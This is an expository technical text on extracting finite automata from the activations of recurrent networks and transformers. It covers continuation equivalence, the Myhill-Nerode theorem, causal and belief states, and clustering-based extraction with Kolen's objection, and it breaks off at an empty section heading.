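# Extracting discrete abstract states from neural network activations

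## Finite automata and neural activations

Neural networks that read sequences, such as text, program code or strings of zeros and ones, store what they have read as vectors, which are lists of real numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. A finite automaton is an older and much simpler model of a device that reads a sequence. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Extracting abstract states from a network means looking for a finite automaton that fits it, with a short list of states to represent the vectors and a rule for moving between them. When this works, a person can draw the automaton on a sheet of paper and check it by hand.

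### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. The strings over the alphabet {0, 1} are ε, 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on, where ε is the empty string. A language here means any set of strings. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a very small computer that determines whether a given string belongs to a particular language.

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each pair of a state and a symbol. The machine reads a string from left to right and accepts it if the last state reached is an accepting one. *Automata, languages, and grammars* (Cristopher Moore, 2019) starts with a machine that accepts strings of a's and b's with no two b's in a row. The machine begins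 in state 1. A b moves it to state 2, and an a moves it back. A second b in a row moves it from state 2 to state 3, which it never leaves. Only states 1 and 2 are accepting.

A DFA's only memory is its current state, and it cannot return to earlier symbols. The number of states is fixed however long the input is, so many languages have no DFA. For example, no DFA can recognize the strings with equally many zeros and ones, because the running difference between the two counts has no upper limit. When a DFA does exist, finding it means working out what one needs to keep track of while reading to give the right answer at the end, a question Moore puts to students.

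For the question "is the number of ones odd?", one needs to keep track of very little. Two states are enough:

| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (initial) | Even | Odd | 0 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 1 |

On the string 1011, this parity machine goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd. It outputs 1, which is correct because the string contains three ones. The symbols read so far are called the history, and any symbols that may follow are called a continuation. The histories 1, 0010 and 111 all leave the machine in Odd, so they are continuation equivalent, meaning that any given continuation leads to the same output after each of them. The state does not record a history's length, the order of its symbols or the exact number of ones, none of which affects later outputs once the parity is known.

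A DFA can only accept or reject. A Moore machine replaces the set of accepting states with an output symbol for each state, so it can have as many different outputs as the task requires. For example, a machine that outputs the remainder when the number of ones is divided by three needs three states, with outputs 0, 1 and 2. Moore machines are named after Edward F. Moore, who described them in 1956, and are unrelated to the lecture notes above. The parity machine can be treated as a DFA or a Moore machine, depending on whether one reads its outputs as accept/reject or as symbols.

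### How networks carry the past

A recurrent neural network reads one symbol at a time and updates a single vector as it goes:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol at step t, hₜ is the activation (the vector of numbers the network has computed at that step), and yₜ is the output. Training fixes the functions f and g, and the network applies the same f at every step. In the simplest common design, f(h, x) = φ(Wh + b(x) + c). The network multiplies the old activation by a matrix W, adds a vector b(x) for the incoming symbol and a constant vector c, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ to each resulting number. A popular choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has a more elaborate f, with gates that control how much of the old activation carries over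 at each step.

These equations have the same form as an automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives one definition that covers both: an alphabet, a set of states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. This describes a DFA if the set of states is finite and the outputs are yes and no, and a recurrent network if the states are all the vectors of d real numbers.

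The overlap is easy to see in a tiny network whose activation is a single number that starts at 0 and updates by hₜ = |hₜ₋₁ − xₜ|. On the string 1011, the activation runs through 1, 1, 0, 1. It only ever takes the values 0 and 1, which correspond to the two states of the parity machine. Trained networks are much less tidy. The recurrent network trained on this task in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) has an activation of 100 numbers, and nothing in its design forces the histories 1 and 111, which have the same parity, to produce the same 100 numbers. Experiments are needed to find out whether training brings them together anyway.

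Transformers, the networks behind current language models, instead keep a separate vector for every position in the sequence. Each vector starts as an encoding of the position and the symbol there, then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream.

Information moves between positions through attention. At position t, an attention layer gives a weight to every position up to and including t, forms a weighted average of vectors computed from the residual streams at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at t. Another component then transforms each position's vector separately and adds the result to the residual stream at that position.

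A recurrent network has to pass everything it will need later through hₜ, whereas a transformer can look back at the whole history at every step. A transformer could in principle compute parity at the last position by collecting all the ones at once, without storing "odd so far" at earlier positions. It also has no function f that takes the previous activation and the next symbol and returns the new activation. In a recurrent network, the repeated use of f allows a transition to lead back to an earlier state, so van Rossem and Saxe consider the automaton picture a less natural fit for transformers.

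Researchers can use a linear probe on both kinds of network. The probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as "odd so far", from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe also predicts well on activations outside its training set, the activations encode that property in an easily readable form.

### The extraction problem

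The problem starts from a trained network and asks for four things: a finite set of abstract states, a map α that assigns each activation to one of them, a transition function δ, and an output function λ. For a recurrent network, a perfect solution satisfies two equations for every activation h that the network can reach and every symbol x:

α(f(h, x)) = δ(α(h), x)

λ(α(h)) = g(h)

The equation for transitions means that letting the network read x and then looking up the abstract state gives the same result as looking up the abstract state first and then following the automaton's transition for x. The equation for outputs means that the automaton and the network produce the same output, after rounding if the network's outputs are real numbers.

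The transition equation is the harder one to satisfy. If α maps two activations to the same abstract state, but the next symbol sends them to different ones, that state needs two transitions for the same symbol and the machine is no longer deterministic. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, points out that a fully deterministic network can therefore look random at the abstract level, because α discards information. Splitting states more finely avoids such conflicts, but giving every history in a finite sample its own abstract state produces a machine that fits the sample perfectly without explaining anything.

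With a transformer, the researcher must also choose which layer and position supply the input to α. A transformer has no f, so the researcher must find the transitions by comparing histories. The arrow for x goes from the abstract state of a history to the abstract state of the same history with x appended.

### What extraction is for

The most common reason for extracting an automaton is to explain the network. *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) trained a small LSTM, with an activation of eight numbers, on sequences from artificial grammars that psychologists had used to study unconscious learning in people. It proposes using the extracted automaton to explain single predictions and as a readable substitute for the whole network on a given data set.

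Others want to check a network before anyone relies on it. Marzouk describes the long-term goal as a compiler that turns a network's weights into a symbolic program, which engineers could debug and verify with ordinary software tools. DFAs suit this purpose because efficient algorithms exist for analyzing them, including for testing whether two DFAs accept the same language. Jacobsson suggests marking the extracted states in which a network makes mistakes, so that one can trace each error to its origin.

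Researchers can also use an automaton to predict a network's behavior. Its finite table determines the output for strings of every length, so an automaton that fit the network exactly would give the network's output on inputs that nobody has tried. In some of the older work, researchers used the network only to find the grammar behind their data.

The link between networks and automata goes back at least to 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts modeled nervous systems as networks of on-off units. Extraction grew out of work around 1990, when Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, and separately Elman, clustered the activations of small recurrent networks and compared the clusters with grammatical states or categories. From 1991 on, Giles and colleagues also recorded the transitions between clusters, which gave them complete DFAs. About fifteen years later, Jacobsson found that this first algorithm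 was still the most widely used, mostly on small networks that accepted or rejected binary strings. In 2018 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted a classical algorithm, which learns a DFA from answers to queries, to recurrent networks, and in 2024 Adriaensen and Maene extracted finite state machines from transformers. Another line of research breaks a transformer's activations into discrete features, usually without identifying transitions between them. Work on automata also continues with *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026), which considers automata that read branching structures instead of strings.

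### Three kinds of claim

A statement such as "this network has learned a two-state automaton" can mean three different things, and each needs its own evidence.

**The machine imitates the network's outputs.** Researchers can establish this without looking inside the network. Vahed and Omlin, for instance, fed a network every string up to a certain length and built a DFA from the answers alone. The relevant measure is agreement with the network, which Jacobsson calls fidelity, rather than accuracy on the task the network was meant to learn. Giles and colleagues sometimes extracted machines that were more accurate on new strings than the original networks, which helps in recovering the grammar but is a defect if the aim is to describe what the network does. Jacobsson compares an extraction method that aims at accuracy to a medical instrument that describes a sick patient as he would be if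 healthy.

Researchers can rarely prove that a network imitates an automaton on every string. Two DFAs with m and n states are equivalent if they agree on all strings shorter than m × n, which Moore sets as an exercise. No such test exists for networks in general. Marzouk proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent language model with ReLU units, whether it is equivalent to a given deterministic automaton with probabilities. Claims of imitation therefore usually rest on a sample of strings.

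**The automaton's states can be read from the activations** with a reasonably simple map α, such as a division into clusters or a linear probe. A network can do its task well and still fail this test for a particular automaton. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland found that the clusters in a successful network did not match the states of the grammar that generated its training data. One likely reason, according to Jacobsson, is that networks often use several clusters where the smallest automaton has one state.

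The map has to be simple because a complicated one can find almost anything. A recurrent network with unlimited precision could encode its whole history in the digits of a single number, and an elaborate enough decoder could then recover any property of that history, even if the network never used it. Kolen raised a related objection in 1993 under the label "fool's gold". The same continuous system can yield machines of entirely different classes, depending on how it is divided up. Jacobsson grants the point but cites a proof by Casey that extraction can in principle succeed when a network robustly implements a finite automaton. For other networks, he prefers to ask how closely the machine approximates the network, which seems a more answerable question.

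Even when an automaton matches a network's outputs and a probe can read the automaton's states from the activations, the network may not compute with the states the probe reads. Suppose a recurrent network's activation consists of two numbers, a and b. Both start at 0 and follow the update |h − x| from the earlier example, but the output depends only on b. The parity machine imitates this network perfectly, and a linear probe reads parity from a without error. Yet changing a from 0 to 1 leaves every later output the same, while making the same change to b flips them all.

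Evidence for a claim of this kind has to come from intervention. In an activation swap, the researcher replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and observes the output. Swapping all of hₜ in a recurrent network proves little, because hₜ determines everything that follows and the output continues as it would have in the other run. To learn something from a swap, the researcher replaces only part of hₜ, such as a or b here, and compares the output with what the automaton predicts.

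## When two histories count as the same state

To extract an automaton from a network, researchers have to decide which activations to merge into one abstract state. Automata theory has an exact rule that two histories can share a state if and only if every continuation leads to the same behavior after both. The rule refers only to behavior, so researchers can apply it to a task before looking inside any network.

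### Continuation equivalence

Let uw stand for the history u followed by the continuation w. Two histories u and v are continuation equivalent with respect to a language L if, for every string w,

uw ∈ L if and only if vw ∈ L.

The string w can be empty, so equivalent histories are either both in L or both outside it. If exactly one of uw and vw is in L for some w, then u and v are not equivalent, and w is called a distinguishing continuation. For a Moore machine, u and v are equivalent if the output after uw equals the output after vw for every w. Each history belongs to exactly one equivalence class.

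The language in this example is the set of strings of a's and b's that never contain aaa. The table below combines each of four histories with each of three continuations. A 1 means the resulting string is in the language, and a 0 means it is not.

| History | Continuation ε (empty) | Continuation a | Continuation aa |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (empty) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| aa | 1 | 0 | 0 |
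| aaa | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four rows differ, so no two of these histories are equivalent. Every other history is equivalent to one of them, because equivalence depends only on whether aaa has already occurred and, if not, how many a's the history ends with. For example, abba is equivalent to a, and any history that ends in b and doesn't contain aaa is equivalent to the empty one.

The empty history and the history a are both in the language, and both stay in it after any one further symbol. The shortest continuation that separates them is aa. Comparing histories only up to the next symbol would therefore merge the two. If the merged state kept the empty history's transition on a, that transition would lead back to the same state, and the machine would wrongly accept aaa and every longer run of a's.

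Mathematicians call the complete table, with a row for every history and a column for every continuation, the Hankel matrix. The classical algorithm L*, which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapted to recurrent networks, uses queries to fill in a finite part of this matrix.

### The Myhill-Nerode theorem

By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, a DFA can recognize a language if and only if the language has finitely many classes of continuation-equivalent histories. The smallest such DFA has one state per class, and any two DFAs of that size that recognize the language differ only in the names of their states.

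The first step of the proof is that two equivalent histories u and v remain equivalent when both gain the same symbol x. If ux and vx were not equivalent, some continuation w would separate them. Then xw would separate u from v, which contradicts their equivalence. The class of ux therefore depends only on x and the class of u.

This is enough to build an automaton whose states are the classes. Let [u] be the class of u. The automaton starts in [ε], the symbol x takes it from [u] to [ux], and the accepting states are the classes whose histories are in L. After reading a string, the automaton is in that string's class, so it accepts exactly the strings in L. In terms of the extraction problem, the map from histories to classes satisfies the transition equation without conflicts.

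No DFA that recognizes L can have fewer states. Suppose a DFA is in the same state after two inequivalent histories. Since the state is its only memory, it will also be in the same state after reading the continuation that distinguishes them. It then accepts both of the resulting strings or rejects both, although only one is in L. Merging inequivalent histories therefore always causes an error on some string, though possibly only on a long one. Keeping equivalent histories in separate states gives the DFA more states than it needs but causes no errors.

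The theorem also gives a short proof that no DFA recognizes the strings with equally many zeros and ones. If i and j differ, the continuation of i ones separates a history of i zeros from a history of j zeros, so there are infinitely many classes.

### Minimizing a finished automaton

Automata that researchers extract from networks often have more states than necessary. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, illustrate the problem with two ways to detect aaa. One automaton keeps track of the last two letters, and the other keeps track of the length of the current run of a's, which takes fewer states. A five-state version of the first design is enough to show how minimization works:

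| State | Next state after a | Next state after b | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| bb (initial) | ba | bb | accept |
| ab | ba | bb | accept |
| ba | aa | ab | accept |
| aa | dead | ab | accept |
| dead | dead | dead | reject |

Minimization begins by sorting the states into two groups, accepting and rejecting. It then splits a group whenever some symbol takes its members to different groups, and repeats this until no group splits.

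In round 1, aa leaves the accepting group because an a takes it to the dead state, while the other three stay in accepting states. In round 2, ba separates from bb and ab because an a takes it to aa, which is now in its own group. Nothing changes in round 3, since bb and ab have the same transitions. Merging them gives four states, which match the four rows of the earlier table.

After round k, two states are in the same group exactly if no continuation of at most k symbols separates them. The procedure starts with two groups, each round that changes anything adds at least one, and an automaton with n states can have at most n groups, so at most n − 2 rounds change anything. A continuation of at most n − 2 symbols can therefore separate any two inequivalent states, as Straubing and Weil show. The four-state machine for aaa reaches this limit, since separating the empty history from a takes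 two symbols.

Edward F. Moore devised this splitting method. For an automaton with n states, its running time grows with n² in the worst case, but Bassino, David and Nicaud proved in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm* (2009) that the average over random automata grows only with n log n. Extra states are thus a minor problem once a correct automaton exists, because a computer can merge them quickly.

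### Causal states

Language models output probabilities rather than verdicts, so the rule needs a probabilistic form. Two histories u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w,

P(w | u) = P(w | v).

Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, call the resulting classes causal states. Repeated splitting finds them, much as in minimization. Histories with the same probabilities for the next symbol start in the same group, and one then splits each group by the probabilities of the next two symbols, the next three, and so on. Stopping at the next symbol would again be a mistake, because some processes have finitely many next-symbol distributions but infinitely many causal states, as Travers and Crutchfield (2011) show in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*.

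Shalizi and Crutchfield prove close counterparts of the Myhill-Nerode results. The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state. The causal state predicts the future as well as the whole history does. Among all groupings of histories that predict equally well, the causal states require the least memory, where memory is the average uncertainty about the current state, in bits. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the definition of causal states to rows of magnetic spins.

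Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" to mean only that one kind of event regularly follows another, with fixed probabilities, so showing that a network computes with such states still requires intervening on the network.

### Belief states

Many random processes come from a hidden Markov model, a machine with a finite set of hidden states. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a hidden state, with probabilities that depend on its current state. An observer sees only the symbols, and the observer's belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states given the history of symbols. Some papers also use the term for any summary of the history that is sufficient for prediction.

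Bayes' rule determines how the belief changes. Let b(i) be the current probability of hidden state i, and let T(i, x, j) be the probability that a machine in i emits x and moves to j. After the symbol x, the new probability of j is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) T(i, x, j) / P(x),

where P(x) is the total probability of x under the current belief.

One example is a two-state source from Travers and Crutchfield, with both parameters set to 1/2. In hidden state A, the source always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In B, it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability. After a 0, the observer knows the source is in A. The next symbol must be a 1, after which A and B are equally likely.

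Suppose a second 1 follows. This can happen in three ways, each with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4: the machine was in A and stayed, was in A and moved to B, or was in B and stayed. The total probability of a 1 is 3/4. Only one of the three cases ends in A, so the belief is now 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B.

The same calculation for a 0 followed by n ones gives a probability of n/(n + 1) for B. Only B can emit a 0, and it does so half the time, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is n/(2(n + 1)). This is 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and it keeps rising towards 1/2, so the histories 0, 01, 011, 0111 and so on all belong to different classes. This process has only two hidden states but infinitely many classes of histories, so no finite automaton can track its probabilities exactly.

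The trouble arises because a 1 emitted from A can lead to either hidden state. In a unifilar model, the current hidden state and the symbol always determine the next hidden state, so an observer who has once identified the hidden state never loses track of it. Most hidden Markov models are not unifilar, and *Divergent Predictive States* (Jurgens and Crutchfield, 2021) shows that these typically have infinitely many belief states. In one of its two-state examples, the possible beliefs form a Cantor set, the fractal that remains after repeatedly cutting the middle out of every interval. The beliefs for a process called mess3 form a triangular fractal, according to *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), and researchers have since looked for such shapes in transformers.

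Even a unifilar model can produce infinitely many classes when histories are finite, as they are for any network. Travers and Crutchfield describe a process that alternates between two differently biased coins, with the first coin chosen at random. They define causal states using infinite histories, which are long enough to determine which coin is next, so the process has only two causal states. Any finite history leaves some uncertainty about which coin is next. If the coins land heads with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the two possible orders by 1.5, so infinitely many different odds can arise as histories get longer.

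Belief states can also be finer than prediction requires. If two hidden states give the same probabilities for every future, shifting belief from one to the other changes no prediction, so two histories with different belief states may still be equivalent.

### Predictive state representations

A process with infinitely many classes of histories may still need very little memory. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) uses a table with a row for each history and a column for each test, meaning a possible sequence of future symbols. Each entry is the probability of the test given the history. Two histories are equivalent exactly when their rows are identical, so this is the probabilistic version of the table for aaa.

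If the process has k hidden states, each row is an average of k fixed rows, one for each hidden state, weighted by the belief. The table's rank is therefore at most k, even if the table has infinitely many different rows. This means the probabilities of at most k core tests determine those of all other tests through fixed weighted sums. A predictive state representation stores the probabilities of the core tests and updates them after each symbol.

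In the two-state source above, "the next symbol is 0" and "the next symbol is 1" can serve as the core tests. After any history, the probability that the next two symbols are both 1 is

P(11) = 0.75 × P(1) − 0.25 × P(0).

After the history 011, P(0) is 1/3 and P(1) is 2/3, which gives 5/12. Negative weights like this one are typical of these representations and make them more general than hidden Markov models. Singh and colleagues cite a process that needs only three core tests but that no finite hidden Markov model can represent.

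For some processes, a short list of numbers can summarize the history even though no short list of abstract states can. An activation is a list of real numbers, so a network could in principle store this summary directly. Any finite automaton extracted from such a network would only approximate it.

### Tolerances and finite horizons

Trained networks rarely give exactly the same probabilities after two different histories. Counting histories as equivalent when their probabilities are close after every continuation allows for small differences, but closeness is not transitive. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the probability that the next symbol is *a* is 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58 after three histories. The histories with 0.50 and 0.54 match, and so do those with 0.54 and 0.58, but 0.50 and 0.58 are too far apart. The choice of which matching pair to merge is arbitrary. Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine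 (2024), in *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, see this as an important drawback of an earlier extraction algorithm, whose clusters were not unique for this reason.

They prefer to divide the range from 0 to 1 into fixed intervals. Two histories are then equivalent if, after every continuation, their probabilities for each next symbol fall in the same interval. This relation is transitive, and equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbol is appended to both, so it gives a unique set of classes. If there are finitely many classes, they form the states of an automaton. However, the borders between intervals are arbitrary. With intervals of width 0.05, the probabilities 0.50 and 0.54 are in the same interval, but 0.549 and 0.551 are not.

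A tolerance can also make the number of classes depend on small differences in probability. Carrasco and colleagues give an example with a single symbol, a, and a tolerance of 0.15. In one model, the probability that the next symbol is a is always 0.5, so all histories are equivalent. In a second model, it is 0.4 after histories of length 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with ever larger gaps, and 0.6 after all others. The two models never differ by more than 0.1, but in the second, no two histories with lengths on that list are equivalent. For example, adding two symbols to histories of lengths 2 and 4 gives lengths 4 and 6, where the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, which differ by more than the tolerance. A network could therefore stay within the tolerance of a one-state machine on every string and still have infinitely many inequivalent histories under the same tolerance.

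Small differences in probability can also add up. If a symbol has probability 0.50 at every step after one history and 0.54 at every step after another, a run of fifty such symbols is about 47 times as likely after the second history.

The other practical limit is that nobody can test every continuation. One distinguishing continuation proves that two histories are inequivalent, but agreement on every tested continuation doesn't prove that they are equivalent. A longer version of an example in Moore's notes is the language of strings whose tenth-to-last symbol is b. If two ten-symbol histories differ only in their last symbol, only continuations of exactly nine symbols distinguish them. The minimal DFA needs 1,024 states, one for each combination of the last ten symbols. Someone who tested all continuations of up to eight symbols would find only 512 classes and would wrongly merge these two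 histories.

For an automaton with n states, testing continuations of up to n − 2 symbols is enough. For a network, we usually have no such n to rely on, so a merge based on tests remains provisional.

### Four ways a network could respect an equivalence

Continuation equivalence describes which histories a task allows a network to treat alike, but does not determine how the network represents them. In the parity task, the histories 1 and 111 are equivalent, and a network that solves the task could treat them alike in four ways.

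A network could compute identical activations after both histories. The one-number network with the update |h − x| does this, since its activation is 1 after each. In a recurrent network, identical activations guarantee identical outputs after every continuation. Identical activations at a single position of a transformer don't guarantee this, because later positions can also attend to earlier ones.

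The activations for odd histories could be near each other and far from those for even histories, which is the pattern that clustering methods look for. Whether they stay near each other depends on the network's update. A gap of 0.001 between two activations grows to more than 1 in ten steps if each step doubles it, but soon becomes negligible if each step halves it.

The activations can also be far apart overall but agree in the directions that later computation uses. For example, a network might have two numbers, one that counts the symbols read so far and one that tracks parity, with an output that depends only on parity. Its activations after 1 and 111 are (1, 1) and (3, 1). The distance between them comes entirely from the count, which doesn't affect the parity or the output. A clustering method that weighted both numbers equally could easily separate these histories.

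Finally, the network could treat the histories alike only in its outputs. Suppose it counts ones modulo four and outputs 1 whenever the count is odd, which solves the parity task perfectly. The count is 1 after the history 1 and 3 after 111, and another 1 changes these to 2 and 0. The difference between the two histories persists in the network's later activations but never affects an output. Replacing a count of 1 with 3 would not change any output either, so a researcher would have to examine the activations to discover that the network has four states, although the task needs only two.

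## Clustering activations into states

The oldest extraction method divides the space of activations into regions and treats each region as an abstract state. It assumes that training brings the activations of equivalent histories close together and keeps those of inequivalent histories apart. Researchers recovered many small grammars this way in the early 1990s. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen objected that the method can also produce a neat automaton from a network that doesn't work like one.

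### The procedure

Much of the early work used second-order recurrent networks, in which each input symbol selects its own weight matrix. The activation is updated by hₜ = σ(W(xₜ)hₜ₋₁), where σ maps every number to between 0 and 1. One number in the activation also serves as the output, and the network accepts a string if this number is above 0.5 after the last symbol.

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, lay an equal-width grid over the activations of such a network:

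1. Divide the range of each of the N numbers in an activation into q equal intervals. This gives qᴺ cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the network's initial activation the initial state.
3. Feed the network each symbol of the alphabet in turn and note which cell the new activation falls in. A cell reached for the first time becomes a new state. A familiar cell only adds a transition.
4. Continue from each new cell, shortest histories first, until no new cells appear. The first activation to reach a cell stands for the whole cell from then on.
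5. Mark a state as accepting if the network's output there is above 0.5, then minimize the automaton.

In the worked example, the activation has two numbers and q is 3, which gives nine cells. The search reaches six of them. The network accepts strings of zeros and ones that don't contain 000. Since this language is the aaa language with different letters, minimization leaves four states.

The main alternative to the grid is k-means clustering. The researcher runs many strings through the network, records the activation after every symbol, and places K centers among the recorded points. The algorithm assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats until the centers barely move. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, then count how often each cluster follows another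 on each symbol. They keep only the most frequent successor for each cluster and symbol, and minimize the resulting automaton. The number of clusters doesn't depend on how many numbers the activation contains, whereas even the coarsest grid, with q = 2, has about 10¹⁵ cells for an activation of 50 numbers.

### When a region mixes two classes

In the aaa language, the empty history and the history a are not equivalent, but the network should accept both, so a clustering could easily put their activations together. Suppose a cluster C holds the activations of all histories equivalent to either one, while histories equivalent to aa and to aaa have clusters of their own. From C, reading an a leads back to C if the history was equivalent to the empty one, but to the cluster for aa if it was equivalent to a, so C has two successors for the same symbol.

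A majority vote settles the conflict wrongly. Of the 27 histories of up to four symbols that don't contain aaa, 15 are equivalent to the empty history, 8 to a and 4 to aa. If each history in C has one vote, the transition for a leads back to C by 15 votes to 8. The transition for b also leads back to C, so the extracted machine never leaves C and accepts every string.

The grid search would build the same faulty machine without detecting a conflict. It would follow only the first activation to reach C, that of the empty history, and find that reading an *a* leads back to C. As Marzouk points out, conflicts appear only when one samples several activations from the same region.

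### Choosing the number of regions

Omlin and Giles increase q from 2 and stop at the first automaton that classifies every training string correctly. This check would reject the faulty machine above if any training string contained aaa. They prefer the smallest q that passes because the resulting automata also had the fewest states, and they expected larger automata to overfit the training strings.

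With k-means, K must be at least the number of states in the minimal automaton, which is usually unknown in advance. The common solution is to choose a large K and let minimization merge the redundant states. For example, the k-means baseline in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) uses 20 clusters.

### Early results

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues trained networks on the first 1,000 strings of a random ten-state grammar, which a program had generated and they had not looked at. Three of four networks learned the training set. A ten-state automaton appeared at q = 2 for one of them and at q = 2, 3 and 4 for another, while other values of q gave machines that all differed and were usually very large. They correctly guessed that the recurring automaton was the grammar. The networks themselves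 usually misclassified under 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols.

Omlin and Giles repeated this kind of experiment on a larger scale, training 25 networks on each of five training sets from another random ten-state automaton. The table gives average error rates on 1,000 random strings of length 100. "Other automata" are those that also fit the training set but came from a larger q.

| Training strings | Networks | Automata from smallest q | Other automata |
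|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.61% | 0.02% | 2.00% |
| 700 | 7.07% | 1.35% | 3.24% |
| 300 | 26.23% | 12.00% | 19.84% |
| 100 | 48.50% | 38.52% | 38.63% |
| 50 | 61.17% | 42.91% | 42.23% |

These errors are relative to the grammar, so they don't measure how closely the automata match the networks. In the first row, the networks and their automata must have disagreed on at least 4.59% of the strings on average, because their average error rates differ by that much.

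The gap can be far larger. Wang and colleagues trained networks on the standard benchmark, seven small languages that Tomita proposed in 1982. The fourth language consists of all binary strings that don't contain 000. After 40 passes through the training data, their network for this language classified every test string of up to 15 symbols correctly. The automaton they extracted from it was also correct on 100,000 strings of length 200, but the network was right on only about 1% of them. Almost every random string of that length contains 000, so the network was accepting almost everything it should have rejected. The automaton therefore matched the network's behavior on short strings but almost never on these long ones.

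Wang and colleagues also ran 130 extractions for each of the seven languages, using ten networks and values of K from 3 to 15. On average, 75% of the extractions produced an automaton with no errors on the test set, ranging from 50% for the third language to 100% for the first. Many of the failures occurred because K was too small.

### Splitting regions that fail to predict

CrySSMEx, an algorithm Jacobsson introduced in 2006, uses conflicts to decide where to divide the activation space. It starts with a single region containing every recorded activation. If activations in a region give different outputs, the algorithm splits the region by output. If the outputs agree but some input symbol leads to several regions, it splits by successor region, using the symbol whose successor is most uncertain. It also merges regions unless the data show that they are not equivalent, and it stops once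 every transition is deterministic.

On the aaa language, an ideal run of CrySSMEx would make the same splits as Moore's minimization. However, CrySSMEx works on a finite sample of activations, which may include no transitions from some regions on some symbols. A missing transition can hide a difference between two regions, so apparent equivalence, like closeness within a tolerance, is not transitive. The choice of which regions to merge can therefore be partly arbitrary.

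In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied the method to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. They used 200 new sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman" and reduced the output to five classes of words. The second machine in the sequence had only five states and revealed a simple strategy of predicting "that" after almost every noun. The next machine, with seven states, also distinguished singular from plural nouns at the start of a sentence. The algorithm needed 38 rounds to reach a deterministic machine, and by then the machines were very difficult to read. Much of the extra size came from cases where several next words were grammatical and the network's choice among them depended on fine details of the history. Some states were based on very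 few observations.

### Kolen's objection

Kolen points out that automata theory merges states by their future outputs, whereas clustering merges them by distance. In some systems, nearby points separate exponentially fast while staying within a bounded region, which is called sensitivity to initial conditions.

Kolen's example is a network of three units that repeatedly applies hₜ₊₁ = tanh(Mhₜ), with a fixed matrix M and no input. It outputs A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He placed 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01, small enough for any ordinary clustering method to treat as one state. The ball stretched after a single step. The points first fell on both sides of the output boundary at step seven, so some gave A and others B. By step fifty they had spread over the whole attractor, the set on which the network's activations eventually settle.

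Smaller regions only postpone the problem. For example, another system that Kolen lists repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with the fractional part of 2x. If the output is 1 when x is at least 1/2 and 0 otherwise, the successive outputs are the binary digits of the starting number. Two numbers in a cell of width 1/1,024 can agree on their first ten digits and differ on every digit after that. Halving the width of the cells adds one more step of agreement. Although the system is deterministic, the transitions of any automaton that uses such cells as states will seem random.

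Kolen's second argument concerns the observer. Suppose an observer checks at regular intervals whether a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel is on the left or the right, and writes down l or r. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and for a given speed the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The records of many wheels with different speeds form a language of strings such as rrrlll and rrrrlll. As with equal numbers of zeros and ones, no finite automaton can recognize this language, but an automaton with a stack for memory can, so the language is context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same wheels produce strings with three runs of nearly equal length. This language is context-sensitive, a more complex class that a single stack can't handle. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a system counts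 as equivalent to a finite automaton.

The second argument is weaker against extraction from a trained classifier. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three different strings per turn, so the unlimited counting comes from pooling wheels of every speed. A classifier also has its own output threshold, which determines the language it accepts regardless of how a researcher divides its activations. The first argument is harder to dismiss because it shows that nearby activations can evolve differently. However, its three-unit network takes no symbols as input and recognizes no language, and the argument does not establish how often this happens in networks trained on languages.

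Wang and colleagues present their experiments as an answer to Kolen. They trained ten networks per language from random initial activations and found that extraction worked about equally well for all of them when K was large enough. This shows that the method is robust to different starting points for training, but it does not test whether nearby activations within one trained network later separate.

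### Clusters that training did not create

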